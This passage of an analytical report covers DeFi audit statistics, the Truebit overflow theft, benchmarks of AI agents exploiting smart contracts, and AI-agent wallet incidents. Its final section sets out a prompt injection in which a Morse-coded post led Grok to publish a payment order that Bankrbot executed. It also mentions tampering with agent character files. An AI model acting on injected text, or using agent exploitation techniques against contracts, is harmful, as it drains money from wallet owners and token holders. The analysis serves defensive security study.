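| Price manipulation | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| Reentrancy, the fault that emptied The DAO | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Stolen private keys | almost none | 24.4% |
| Phishing and other deception | almost none | 19.5% |
| Compromised suppliers or software components | almost none | 3.1% |
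| Abuse of governance votes | almost none | 2.7% |

Thefts of the last four types make up 49.6% of the losses. Beyer attributes this to the limited scope of audits, which cover source code but not keys, staff or suppliers.

Beyer acknowledges that low losses from logic errors could mean that auditors are very good at catching them, since nobody can steal through an error that the team has fixed. The table shows where the remaining danger lies, but not whether auditors are wasting their time.

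Some of Beyer's other statements don't match the data. Beyer says that serious findings stayed within 15% to 17% of the total in every complete year, but the share was 22.7% in 2022 and fell each year after that, to 15.0% in 2025. Beyer also says that nine of the twelve largest thefts from audited projects had causes outside a normal audit's scope. The number is eight by the causes listed, because the $80 million theft from Fei and Rari was a reentrancy attack, which auditors routinely look for.

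The 49.6% also depends on how Beyer classified two thefts. Beyer describes Ronin as a theft of keys but must have counted it elsewhere, because these four types of theft totaled only $502 million in 2022, less than Ronin alone. Including Ronin raises the share to about 58%, leaving out Bybit instead lowers it to about 38%, and doing both gives about 48%, so "roughly half" is a fair summary.

That summary covers exchanges and wallet companies as well as DeFi. Among DeFi protocols, Immunefi found that the share of losses from stolen keys and similar failures fell from 30.7% in 2022 to 10.3% in 2025. Beyer's figure for 2025 is 70.8%, but it would be about 25% without Bybit. The thefts from Drift and Kelp DAO reversed the decline in DeFi within three weeks.

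Beyer, who works for the audit firm Oak Security, concludes that audits are "narrowly effective but broadly incomplete". An auditor has an obvious interest in calling audits effective, and calling them incomplete could also help sell additional reviews of key handling and staff procedures.

### A few thefts make up most of the losses

Eight of the 218 thefts in Beyer's data account for half of the money stolen, and twenty account for 71.4%. CoinGecko, a data company, found a similar concentration from January 2025 to July 2026. The ten largest attacks in that period accounted for more than 72.5% of the $3.63 billion lost, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bitcoin and Crypto Security Losses Hit $3.63 Billion*.

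The average loss in Beyer's phishing cases was $126 million but the median was $6.5 million, so the average is a poor guide to a typical loss. Half of Beyer's total comes from eight thefts, so percentages of money lost depend heavily on whom the thieves chose to rob, and North Korean groups probably chose several of those targets. These percentages are much weaker evidence about the causes of theft than 218 independent cases would be.

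The median theft in the first half of 2026 was $413,000. A team that sized its precautions for that loss could not protect a protocol with $550 million in deposits, because attackers who spend six months on a target are after sums that large.

### Was the flaw in the part the auditors checked?

Gattermayer and colleagues recorded 135 thefts between 1 January and 29 June 2026, which cost $939.86 million. They found public audits from before the theft for 68 of the victims, found no audit for 35, and couldn't tell for the other 32. For the 68, they read every public report they could find and checked whether the thief's route went through anything the auditors had reviewed.

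| Thief's route | Thefts | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Outside every audit's scope | 46 | $681.0 million |
| Inside the scope of at least one audit | 20 | $35.2 million |
| Unclear | 2 | $5.1 million |

The 46 thefts outside the scope of the audits account for 94.4% of the 68 victims' losses. Most of those losses came from Drift and Kelp DAO, and without these two the share falls to 72.1%. The other thefts outside the scope averaged about $2.4 million each, not much more than the $1.8 million average for those inside it.

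Resolv, which issued a token meant to stay worth one dollar, is a typical case apart from its number of audits, which Hacken's *Q1 2026 Security Report* puts at 18. In March an attacker used stolen credentials to get from Resolv's code repository into its cloud systems, and from there to the key that authorised new tokens. The attacker created 80 million unbacked tokens and stole about $25 million.

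Gattermayer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how well audits work because they have no information on projects that weren't robbed. They also note that only one person judged the scope of each incident, and nobody checked the results independently. Their "outside" group includes both stolen keys and new code that a team launched after its audit, which are very different problems. A second audit could have caught a flaw in the new code.

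Two of the three researchers work for ack3, the security company that published the dataset. It sells reviews in which an AI system scans more than the code the client submitted, so the finding helps sell its product. Still, others who count differently also attribute a low share of attacks to flaws that auditors had a chance to see. CoinGecko's figure is about 11%, although news reports disagree about whether that is a share of all attacks or only of those on audited projects.

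Older data show a similar pattern. Feng and colleagues compared the audit reports for 43 attacked projects from 2018 to 2022 with the flaws the thieves used. In 25 cases, the report didn't mention the flaw. In 11, the auditors had looked for that type of flaw but missed it. In the other seven, they had reported it, but three project teams did nothing about it and a fourth fixed only part of it.

Those four teams are the clearest examples of neglect, because auditors had warned them about the problem. They are less than a tenth of the 43, so ignored warnings explain few of these thefts.

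#### Who chooses the scope

The incentive argument may apply earlier, when the team decides what to have audited. The team chooses the scope and pays for the audit, and since token prices barely depend on which audit report a project has, it gains little by adding its staff's laptops to the scope.

Outsiders can't easily check those laptops either. Nexus Mutual doesn't cover losses from phishing, malware or stolen keys, partly because, it says, verifying a team's practices is "incredibly difficult". If a specialist in these risks struggles to tell which teams are careful, depositors probably can't, so Ahnert and colleagues' model would predict underinvestment in this kind of security.

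That model doesn't need a token, however. An exchange's customers can't see how it guards its keys, and Beyer counts 24 thefts from exchanges, totaling $2.28 billion, compared with 48 thefts from lending protocols, totaling $736 million. Exchanges may just hold more money. But customers' inability to see security spending seems to explain these thefts better than token funding, which would at most make the problem worse.

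### Why the audit rates disagree

Companies that sell security services often publish the share of hacked projects that had been audited. Their figures range from 20% for the hundred largest hacks between 2014 and 2024, in Halborn's *Top 100 DeFi Hacks 2025*, to 91.96% for 2022, in *Smart Contract Audits Have Failed* (Fang, 2023). Halborn sells audits, and Fang's company sells a monitoring service as an alternative to relying on them.

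| Source | What it counts | Share with an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Halborn | 100 largest hacks, 2014–2024 | 20% |
| Hacken | 28 attacks on contracts, first quarter of 2026 | 21% |
| Feng and colleagues | Exploited flaws, 2018–2022 | about 23% |
| Beyer | 218 thefts, including from exchanges, 2022 to March 2026 | 48% |
| Gattermayer and colleagues | 135 thefts, first half of 2026 | 50% |
| CoinGecko | 245 attacks, including on exchanges, January 2025 to July 2026 | 60% |
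| Fang | Hacked contracts, 2022 | 92% |

Much of the gap comes from different ways of handling missing information. Gattermayer and colleagues' 50% counts the 32 unknown cases among their 135 thefts as unaudited. Dropping those cases gives 66%, and assuming they were all audited gives 74%. If "audited" means that auditors had reviewed the part that failed, the share is 15%. An earlier edition, Halborn's *Top 100 DeFi Hacks*, has the same problem. It counts 20% of the projects as audited and 39% as not, leaving 41% unaccounted for.

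The choice of incidents also matters. A list of only the largest thefts will contain more big projects, which buy more audits, while a list that goes back to 2014 will include years when few projects had audits. Researchers don't agree on what to count even for the first half of 2026 alone. QuillAudits' *Quill Ledger H1 2026 DeFi Security Report* lists 87 incidents for that period, Gattermayer and colleagues list 135, and Sypalo and Syrotin (2026) list 224.

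None of this fully explains Fang's figure of 91.96%. Beyer's total for 2022 is similar to Fang's ($2.91 billion and $2.81 billion), but only 23 of the 46 victims Beyer counts had audits. Fang describes the 91.96% as a share of money in one sentence and of contracts in another, and offers the underlying list only on request. Until others can check that list, Beyer's 50% is the better estimate for 2022.

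### What the odds can tell us

A high audit rate among victims means little until we know how common audits are among all projects. If 90% of victims had audits and so did 90% of all projects, audited projects would be as likely to be robbed as unaudited ones.

Beyer's data contain 105 victims with an audit and 113 without. Landsman and colleagues found that about 46% of DeFi protocols had an audit before launch. If the two samples describe the same population, then

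$$\frac{\text{risk with an audit}}{\text{risk without}} = \frac{105/113}{0.46/0.54} \approx \frac{0.93}{0.85} \approx 1.09.$$

On these numbers, audited projects were about 9% more likely to be victims, a ratio of about 1.09. Allowing for chance, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.84 to 1.42. The estimate is close to the one Landsman and colleagues got by matching similar protocols, but the agreement may be a coincidence, since the calculation depends heavily on both inputs. Replacing Beyer's 48% with Halborn's 20% gives a ratio of 0.29, which makes audits look very protective, while replacing it with Fang's 92% gives about 13, which makes them look very harmful.

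The 46% is probably too low for this purpose. It includes only audits before launch, whereas Beyer counts any audit before the theft. Most of the protocols it covers are also tiny, while Rekt tends to report on thefts large enough to be news. If 70% of the protocols worth robbing had an audit, the ratio would be 0.40. However, Beyer's victims include 24 exchanges and seven wallet companies, to which a figure for DeFi protocols doesn't apply.

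Even an accurate ratio of 1.09 would be hard to interpret. Suppose that in every 1,000 unaudited protocols, thieves rob 20 through faults in the code and 20 through keys, staff or suppliers, and that an audit prevents half of the first group and none of the second. Audited protocols would then suffer 30 thefts per 1,000. But if they also hold more money and attract 45% more attacks, they would suffer 43.5, which is 1.09 times the unaudited rate. The ratio would be the same if audits prevented nothing and audited protocols attracted 9% more attacks.

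## Old contracts and cheap AI bug-finding

A smart contract keeps running for as long as its blockchain does, so if people leave money in it, thieves can keep looking for flaws long after the developers have moved on. Truebit lost $26.44 million this way on 8 January 2026, according to Gattermayer and colleagues.

### Truebit

Truebit runs computations outside Ethereum and proves the results to smart contracts. It launched on Ethereum in April 2021 after months of near silence from its team. Buyers still quickly put about $130 million into a contract that sold the project's token, TRU. Rekt's *Big if TrueBit* attributes this partly to a false rumour that Vitalik Buterin had co-written the project's white paper. Days later, TRU's price fell from $1.40 to $0.20 in two hours.

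The contract created new TRU for anyone who paid in ether, and it bought TRU back for ether from its reserve. If the reserve is R and the supply of tokens is S, the pricing rule reconstructed in BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2026) comes to

$$\text{cost of buying } a \text{ tokens} = \frac{4R\,(a^2 + 2aS)}{S^2}, \qquad \text{payment for selling } a \text{ tokens} = \frac{aR}{S}.$$

Someone who bought a tenth of the existing supply would pay 0.84R. Only a quarter of that would go into the reserve, so selling the tokens back immediately would return about 0.11R, a loss of 87%. This gap was meant to deter quick speculation.

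The flaw was in how the contract calculated prices. Ethereum contracts store whole numbers up to a fixed maximum, and in older versions of Solidity, the main language for writing such contracts, a sum that passes the maximum starts again from zero. Suppose the maximum is 999 and the price is (600 + 401) ÷ 25. The right answer is 40, but the sum wraps around to 1, and 1 ÷ 25 rounds down to zero. Truebit's developers had guarded the multiplications and divisions against this, but they missed one addition. The thief placed an order so large that its price came out as zero, sold the free tokens back for ether, and repeated this until the reserve was almost empty.

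No ordinary customer would place such an order, so the fault could go unnoticed for years. Fixing it would have taken one extra check, which newer versions of Solidity make automatically. (BlockSec and Rekt's *Truebit* disagree about which old version the team used, but neither version made the check.)

Truebit's team had not disappeared. On its undated website, *Don't just trust, verify*, the company promotes a newer service and encourages users to move to it, while saying the Ethereum version is "still available". CertiK's *Truebit Incident Analysis* shows that the old contract sat behind a proxy, a fixed address that passes calls to code that a key holder can replace. Somebody could therefore probably have repaired it. But Truebit never published the source code or an audit, so outsiders had to work from machine code. That discouraged honest reviewers more than the thief, who seems to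 have spent weeks preparing and had robbed a smaller project twelve days earlier.

By then the speculation had long ended. According to BlockSec's figures, about 8,539 ether backed 162 million TRU, or roughly $0.16 a token at that day's ether price, which was about what TRU was trading for. Buyers evidently valued the token only for the ether they could get back. A team in that position has little to gain from the old contract, which fits the weak-incentives explanation. But the team did have something to lose, because Truebit's new service requires its operators to put up TRU as collateral, and the theft made TRU almost worthless. As with Ronin's forgotten permission, the repair was so cheap that neglect seems more likely than a decision to save money.

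### Was Secret Network robbed with AI?

Secret Network, a blockchain that hides its users' transactions, lost $4.67 million from a bridge on 10 June 2026. The thief created unbacked tokens and redeemed them for real ones. Nobody noticed for seven days, until a transfer failed because the bridge's account was empty, according to The Block's *Secret Network’s Axelar bridge drained for $4.67 million in infinite-mint exploit* (2026).

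The contract did not check where its instructions came from. Yellow's *Secret Network’s $4.67M Bridge Heist Started With One Missing Check* says that the flaw had been in the code since 2023, that it survived a migration in March 2026, and that nobody requested an outside audit when Secret first built the bridge. The Defiant's *Secret Network's Axelar Bridge Drained $4.67M via Infinite-Mint Flaw* reports that Secret and Axelar, the network at the other end of the bridge, then argued over who was responsible for the contract.

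ThreatCluster's *Secret Network Migrates to Arbitrum After $4.7M AI-Driven Hack* reports that the team later proposed moving its token to another blockchain and cited the growing risk of AI-assisted attacks. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* states that the attackers themselves used AI tools. But an AI system wrote that entry from news reports, and neither page includes logs, code or other evidence that AI was used in the theft. The claim may have started as a general remark that AI makes old code riskier. Blaming AI also suits the team, since the obvious alternative explanation is a missing check that nobody paid an auditor to find.

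The thief may well have used AI, since so many programmers now do, but there is no direct evidence of it in this case or the Truebit case. Experiments provide better evidence that AI threatens old contracts.

### When thieves ignored most flaws

Most flawed contracts used to be fairly safe because robbing them wasn't worth the effort. In *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities*, Perez and Livshits (2019) collected the results of six academic tools that scan contracts for common mistakes. The tools had flagged 23,327 of 821,219 contracts. Perez and Livshits searched more than 20 million past transactions for signs that anyone had used the flaws, and found that 463 of the flagged contracts (1.98%) may have been exploited. Thieves had taken at most 8,487 ether, or 0.27% of the money in the flagged contracts.

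Many of the warnings were wrong. Three of the tools looked for reentrancy, the fault in The DAO, and for any two of them, at most 24% of the contracts flagged by either were flagged by both. Most of the ether was in a few large contracts whose supposed flaws were false alarms or could not be exploited in practice.

Thieves took an average of at most 18 ether per exploited contract, or about $3,700 at the price Perez and Livshits used. To do so, a thief had to sort through thousands of doubtful warnings and write a working attack for each real one. That work took scarce expert time, and an AI agent can now do some of it. An agent can also test its attack on a simulated copy of the blockchain, which filters out false alarms without a person checking them.

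### What the experiments measured

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, introduced SCONE-bench, a test built from 405 contracts that thieves robbed between 2020 and 2025. They left out thefts that depended on stolen keys or deceiving people. Each agent got a contract's source code, a simulated blockchain from just before the theft, a large starting balance and an hour to take the money. It had eight tries at each contract and needed to succeed only once.

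Ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts. Some may have seen accounts of these thefts during training, so Xiao and colleagues separately examined thefts that happened after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 13 of 20 such contracts, worth $3.7 million. Three leading models together took $4.6 million, but two contracts accounted for 92% of that, so the total is a poor measure of how many contracts are at risk. The success rate is a better measure, and it rose from 2% to 56% in a year.

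The more revealing experiment used 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found two previously unknown flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. That is $1,738 per flaw, and each flaw was worth $1,847 on average, so an attacker would have made a profit of $109 per flaw.

That profit is tiny, but the cost is falling. Over four generations of Claude models, the typical amount of text a model had to process to produce a working attack fell by 70%. If the cost of scanning fell as much, a thief would break even at about $520 per flaw, and many small, forgotten contracts would be worth scanning.

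EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, uses flaws from 40 audits, most of them public contests in which reviewers compete to find bugs. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex carried out 71% of the attacks, compared with 33% for GPT-5 about six months earlier. Models were worse at finding and repairing flaws, with best scores at the first release of 45.6% and 41.5%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenAI notes that these agents worked on an empty test blockchain, without the money and other contracts that surround a real one. OpenZeppelin (2026) also found at least four flaws labelled "high severity" that nobody could exploit in practice.

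Two later studies tested agents on real thefts and got very different results. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) used 22 thefts that happened after every model in the test had been released. The best agent found 65% of the flaws, but none of the 110 attempts to exploit them made a profit. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 541 thefts. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, took on average 43.7% of what the original thief had taken.

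| Test | Contracts or flaws | What the agent had to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, Xiao and colleagues | 405 robbed contracts | Find the flaw and take the money | 13 of 20 recent cases |
| EVMbench, OpenAI | 117 flaws from 40 audits | Take the money on a test blockchain | 71% |
| Peng and colleagues | 22 thefts from 2026 | Take the money without hints | 0 of 110 attempts |
| CyberChainBench, Huang and colleagues | 541 thefts, 200 of them used for attacks | Take the money, given the flaw's type and location | 43.7% of the original profit |

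Differences in set-up probably account for much of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues told each agent which function was faulty and what kind of fault it had, while Peng and colleagues gave no such help and made the agents assemble the tokens they needed for the attack. Xiao and colleagues didn't point out the flaw either, but they gave the agents eight tries and plenty of money. An agent that only finds flaws is still useful to a human thief, who can supply whatever it lacks. Peng and colleagues conclude that agents can't replace human auditors. One of the three researchers works for BlockSec, which sells audits, though the test itself seems fair.

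Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores are best read as minimums. Prices also vary widely. In Huang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 scored 43.7% and cost $2.39 per attack, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.6% and cost $0.37.

### Why hacks come early and old code still gets robbed

Landsman and colleagues found that nearly 80% of DeFi hacks came within six months of launch, which seems to conflict with all this. But that share doesn't measure the risk to older protocols that still hold a lot of money, because few protocols have much left to steal after a year or two. Suppose 1,000 protocols launch, and thieves rob 40 in the first six months and 10 over the next four years. Then 80% of the thefts come early. If only 50 protocols still hold a lot of money after the first six months, the 10 later thefts hit a fifth of them, or about 2.5% every six months, compared with 4%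 for new protocols. The figure of 50 is invented, but it shows how an old contract that is still full of money could carry a risk not far below that of a new one.

The two studies also cover different periods and projects. The protocols Landsman and colleagues studied had all launched by January 2025, before agents could do much of this work. Gattermayer and colleagues studied thefts from the first half of 2026, and in 20 of them the thief exploited something that auditors had already reviewed. The closest relevant audits had a median age of 18 months, with a range of 3 to 56 months. Only three were less than six months old, while eight were at least two years old.

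The flaws were probably at least as old as the audits that missed them. But 20 thefts is a small sample, and it leaves out victims with no audit, such as brand-new projects, and code that a team added after its audit, so it doesn't establish the age of a typical victim. It does show that a contract can pass an audit, stay in use for a year, and still be unsafe.

A contract gets safer with age only if skilled people look for its flaws and report them. Few people had looked closely at Truebit's contract, so its five years of survival were little evidence that it was safe. Cheaper agents also make it worth searching code again, including code that thieves once considered too obscure. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* concludes that an audit from three years ago is "almost worthless nowadays in most cases". The firm sells audits and an AI auditing tool, and its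 claim goes too far, since any flaw that the old audit removed is still gone. But the audit now gives less assurance that no other flaws remain.

zkSecurity cites the security firm PeckShield's count of 16 hacks in January 2026, about 40 a month from April to June and a record 50 in August. August's losses were only about half of July's. More thefts of smaller sums are what one would expect if searching had become cheap. However, the counts don't include the age of the code or whether the thieves used AI, and hurried teams shipping AI-written code could produce the same pattern.

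The new-code explanation therefore needs amending, because the risk seems to depend less on a contract's age than on how thoroughly people have searched it for bugs and how much money it holds. Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful link between how long a contract had been live and how much an attack on it earned. The amount of money in the contract mattered most.

### Who would defend an abandoned contract?

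Defenders can use the same agents, and they could start before a contract goes live, as Xiao and colleagues argue. OpenAI has promised $10 million in credits for defensive work and free scans for widely used open-source projects. Scanning costs so little that even a weak incentive should be enough to justify it. A team that bore only a thousandth of Truebit's loss would have had about $26,000 at stake, so a $3 scan would have been worth buying if it cut the chance of the theft by about one in 9,000.

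After a scan, somebody still has to read the report, decide whether the flaw is real, write a repair that doesn't break the contract, and deploy it. Agents remain poor at repairs. GPT-5.5 produced patches that stopped the attack and let ordinary transactions through in 23.4% of Huang and colleagues' cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped almost every attack, but its patches almost always broke the contract for everyone.

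A team doesn't have to fix every flaw in a retired contract, because it can close the contract and return the money, but some teams never do. The lending protocol Abracadabra lost $1.8 million in October 2025 from contracts it had labelled obsolete but left running, according to Rekt. In June 2026 thieves stole about $2.2 million from the retired service Aztec Connect, and within days they took about as much again through a different flaw.

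Often nobody can repair or close the contract. Of the 541 robbed contracts that Huang and colleagues studied, 388 had no proxy, so no one could replace their code. The largest current example is Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. In December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation warned that the cryptography Tornado Cash relies on was no longer safe, but the Foundation could only advise users to withdraw their funds. Tornado Cash held about $491 million at the time, according to White's *Assume it's cooked*.

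Token funding can also create a weakness when a project declines. Neutron, a blockchain, went into maintenance mode in June 2026. An attacker then bought $20,200 of its voting tokens and used them to win a vote that handed over control of two applications holding $9.5 million. Operators halted the network, but the attacker got away with $1.8 million (White, *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*). The code worked as designed, but the price of the votes had collapsed while the amount of money they controlled had not. This can't happen to a project that has no voting token.

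Even when a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw, the contract's money may not be safe. Xiao and colleagues' agents found flaws in two contracts, and the researchers tried to warn the developers. One didn't reply, and they could find no way to reach the other. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money from the first contract and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agents found the flaw in the second, a thief used it to take about $1,000. There is usually no bounty for reporting a flaw in an abandoned contract, while a thief who exploits it can keep all the money.

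Shared defence could fill some of this gap. The Security Alliance, known as SEAL, runs an emergency hotline for hacked projects. Projects can also authorise its volunteers in advance to move endangered money to safety, but a team must sign up before it disbands. In late 2026 three of SEAL's initiatives sought $370,000 in a public funding round. Harrison (2026) reports in *Security Alliance’s latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave* that they had raised $206 when a contributor complained, and about $47,000 soon afterwards. Large firms support SEAL in other ways, so one disappointing round doesn't mean it has no money. But everyone benefits from a shared hotline whether or not they donate, so each project has a reason to let others pay.

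The round is part of a programme that uses leftover ether from The DAO. In January 2026 the programme's organisers pledged more than 75,000 ether to Ethereum security. That was worth about $116 million when Harrison wrote. To qualify for money from that pool, an initiative must raise a quarter of its target from other donors, and none of SEAL's three had done so. An abandoned project would have nobody to apply on its behalf.

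That leaves the depositors, who can protect themselves by withdrawing. On the day before the theft, Truebit's token holders could have sold their tokens back to the contract for about $0.16 each. But they had no warning, and Truebit had never published the code, where they might have found signs of the danger.

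## The Grok wallet theft and the ElizaOS memory attacks

A thief needs a flaw in the code or somebody's key to rob a smart contract, but a message can be enough when a language model controls the money. On 4 May 2026 someone sent a post in Morse code to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and used it to take about $174,000 worth of tokens from a wallet linked to Grok without ever having the wallet's key.

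### How agents came to hold tokens

The trend of pairing agents with tokens began in late 2024. Truth Terminal, a chatbot known for its philosophical posts on X, was an early success. As Patlan, Sheng and colleagues recount in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), the venture investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin with no conditions, and by December 2024 its holdings were worth $37.5 million. An organisation of token holders called ai16z DAO then built ElizaOS, free software for making agents that trade, post on social media and analyse markets. By early 2025, agents built with it managed more than $25 million.

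Virtuals Protocol built a business on this idea, with a platform for launching agents that each have their own token. The platform also has a token, VIRTUAL. Decentralised.co's *Building a Virtual Nation*, an article produced jointly with Virtuals, describes the aim as letting ordinary people own shares in machines that earn money. One of the platform's best-known agents, aixbt, comments on crypto markets, and people who hold its token can use its analysis service. Bankr, a separate company, built an agent that carries out crypto orders written in plain language, including orders posted publicly on X.

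Some agents acquire tokens without their developers' help. In February 2026, strangers created a token named after the agent Lobstar Wilde soon after the agent launched, and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. Every trade in the token also paid a fee into the wallet. By the end of that weekend, the wallet held more than $300,000, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*.

Trading fees complicate the short-horizon argument, because a founder who collects them can profit from the first day without selling any tokens. A lock-up on the founder's tokens wouldn't prevent that. Testing the argument on Virtuals, aixbt, ElizaOS and Bankr would require knowing what each team earned and when it could sell its tokens, and accounts of their security failures don't include that information.

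### What Virtuals had in place

VIRTUAL's market value reached $5 billion on 2 January 2025. The next day, a security researcher known as Jinu publicly described a flaw in the platform's contract. Jinu had already asked the team on Discord whether it ran a bug bounty, and learned that it didn't. The team then reportedly closed the channel where Jinu had raised the flaw, according to Lim's *Virtuals Protocol Patches Bug Flagged By Security Researcher*. An hour after the public post, the team announced a fix and said it was working on a bounty.

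The contract failed to check a threshold that new agent tokens have to reach. Roy (2025) reported in *Virtuals Protocol fixes bug but VIRTUAL token falls 8%* that an attacker could have used this to block the creation of agent tokens, while Lim reported that the flaw could have stopped tokens from moving to the exchange Uniswap. Either attack would have interrupted Virtuals' business without stealing its users' money. Auditors had reviewed the contract before Jinu found the flaw. VIRTUAL's price fell by between 6% and 8%, but it had just hit a record high and might have fallen anyway.

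Virtuals took almost seven months to open the promised bounty. It first paid for an open review contest from 17 April to 7 May 2025, in which outside researchers found 32 distinct flaws, according to Code4rena's *Virtuals Protocol Findings & Analysis Report* (2025). The bounty opened on 31 July with a top reward of $200,000, according to Immunefi's *Virtuals Protocol* (2025).

Virtuals could probably have afforded a bounty earlier. At January's price, selling 0.01% of all VIRTUAL tokens would have raised about $500,000, more than twice the top reward. The incentive argument fits the order of events better, since the team had an audit to point to and put off the bounty until a stranger embarrassed it. But Virtuals was not unusual, since most protocols launch without a bounty.

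The contest also covered only smart contracts, but agents could be attacked in other ways. Patlan and colleagues cite a demonstration in which outsiders hacked into Virtuals' systems and changed agents' character files, the standing instructions that shape how an agent behaves, to make the agents promote fraudulent tokens.

### Was aixbt tricked?

In March 2025 aixbt sent about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000, to an attacker. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* gives two explanations that seem to conflict. The summary at the top attributes the loss to malicious prompting, but the agent's maintainer, who uses the name 0rxbt, said it was "not a result of agent manipulation" and that somebody had gained access to the agent's control dashboard.

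Both accounts could be true if the intruder used the dashboard to feed the agent two malicious replies and the agent followed them. In that case the break-in mattered more than the model, because a simple program that made scheduled payments would also have obeyed whoever controlled its dashboard. The maintainer had some reason to prefer this version, since an agent that strangers can persuade to send them money is worth less than one with a badly guarded login, but nobody seems to have produced evidence against it.

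### How a post emptied Grok's wallet

The Grok theft involved a wallet, two pieces of software and a token, each with a different owner or none:

- Grok is a language model made by the company xAI. It answers publicly when X users tag it.
- Bankrbot is Bankr's agent. It watches X for orders and carries them out on Base, a blockchain.
- Bankr's system created the wallet automatically, as it does for every X account that interacts with the service. Nobody at xAI administered it.
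- The tokens were DRB, short for DebtReliefBot, which has its own community of holders.

Bankr's founder, who uses the name 0xDeployer, says that whoever controls an X account controls the Bankr wallet attached to it. This is a problem for Grok's account because anyone on X can get it to post something, though most people would find the arrangement reasonable for their own accounts.

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* give roughly this sequence:

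1. Grok's wallet held a Bankr Club membership, which came as a non-fungible token, a one-of-a-kind token that can serve as a pass. The membership switched on the wallet's full power to send money. BeInCrypto reported that the attacker had given it to the wallet as a gift, while CryptoSlate reported only that the attacker had found it there.
2. The attacker sent Grok a post containing Morse code mixed with odd formatting.
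3. Grok decoded it and posted the result in plain English. The result was a payment order that tagged Bankrbot.
4. Bankrbot treated the post as an order from the wallet's owner, then signed and sent three billion DRB to the attacker's address.
5. The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them. The attacker's X profile disappeared within minutes.

This is a prompt injection. It worked because a language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside material as one stream of text, and nothing reliably marks which parts it should follow. Decoding Morse code is also a harmless request in itself, and a helpful chatbot will usually do it. Grok's answer became dangerous only when other software treated it as a payment order.

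Bankr's software was missing a check. Bankrbot could confirm that the post came from Grok's account, but not that anyone responsible for the account wanted to pay. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with authority uses it on behalf of somebody who has none. Under Bankr's rule for identifying the owner, any X user could potentially act as the owner of Grok's wallet.

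An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored all replies from Grok to stop one model from injecting instructions into another. The developers dropped the block when they rewrote the agent, probably because nobody had listed the old agent's safeguards and checked that the new one still had them. As with Ronin's forgotten permission, cost was probably not the reason.

CryptoSlate suggests a control for every stage, such as screening decoded text before Grok publishes it. The most useful are a list of approved recipients, a spending limit and confirmation by a person, which don't depend on a model behaving well. A limit of $1,000 a day would have cut the first day's loss by more than 99%.

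Bankr already had some of these safeguards. Its documentation described a read-only mode and lists of approved recipients, and account owners could turn off payments triggered by X replies, according to 0xDeployer. (BeInCrypto describes that last option as new.) But the safeguards were optional, and Grok's wallet had no one to turn them on. Bankr could have turned the restrictions on by default, but that would have made its service less convenient, since sending money by posting a reply was part of the appeal.

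### Who lost and who paid

Estimates of the loss run from $150,000 to $200,000, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*. BitcoinWorld's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain* gives the security firm SlowMist's figure of $174,570. 0xDeployer said 80% of the funds had been returned, and SlowMist put the share at 80% to 88%, so by SlowMist's loss figure the attacker kept about $21,000 to $35,000.

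SlowMist described the remainder as an unofficial bug bounty. The DRB Task Force, which spoke for holders of the token, called the whole incident theft and said the attacker had offered the money back only after the community obtained his personal details. Theft sounds like the right word, because a researcher who wanted a bounty could have demonstrated the fault with one token instead of three billion.

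It is hard to say who the victim was, because nobody at xAI had been looking after the money. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) lists DRB's holders among those harmed, presumably because the attacker's sales pushed down the price. Bankr said it didn't hold the wallet's keys, but SlowMist called the wallet custodial, meaning that a company holds the keys for the user. Who held the keys matters for legal responsibility, but in practice Bankr's software could spend the money, since it signed the transfer after reading a public post.

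The incentive argument fits this case, since Bankr had little of its own money at stake. SlowMist also lists a later attack on Bankr, in which the thief reached 14 users' wallets and took about $440,000, and blames prompt injection through the same link between Grok and Bankrbot. If SlowMist is right, the stronger block on Grok's account that Bankr announced after the first theft didn't close the route, though the log entry may mistakenly include details from the earlier case. This time Bankr suspended the feature and promised to repay everyone from its treasury, which gave it a strong financial reason of its own to take at least the cheapest precautions.

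### Lobstar Wilde's mistake

The Lobstar Wilde agent gave away more than the Grok thief took, at least on paper, even though no one attacked it. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, launched the agent on 20 February 2026 with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. He told it to make no mistakes and to document its progress towards a million dollars. He built it with the agent framework OpenClaw and wrote that developers should shape an agent's personality and motivations instead of telling it what not to do.

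The agent had a habit of sending small amounts of its token, LOBSTAR, to people who asked for help. An X user wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. The agent tried to send about $300 worth of LOBSTAR but sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens, worth about $441,000 at the market price.

According to Pash's explanation, as SolanaFloor reported it, the agent's session crashed because one of its tools had a name longer than the system allowed. The crash came before the system could save the agent's working memory. In the new session, the agent still had its personality files and long-term notes but no record that it already owned 5% of the token supply. It bought a small amount of LOBSTAR for the gift, looked at its balance, mistook all 52 million tokens for the new purchase, and sent them.

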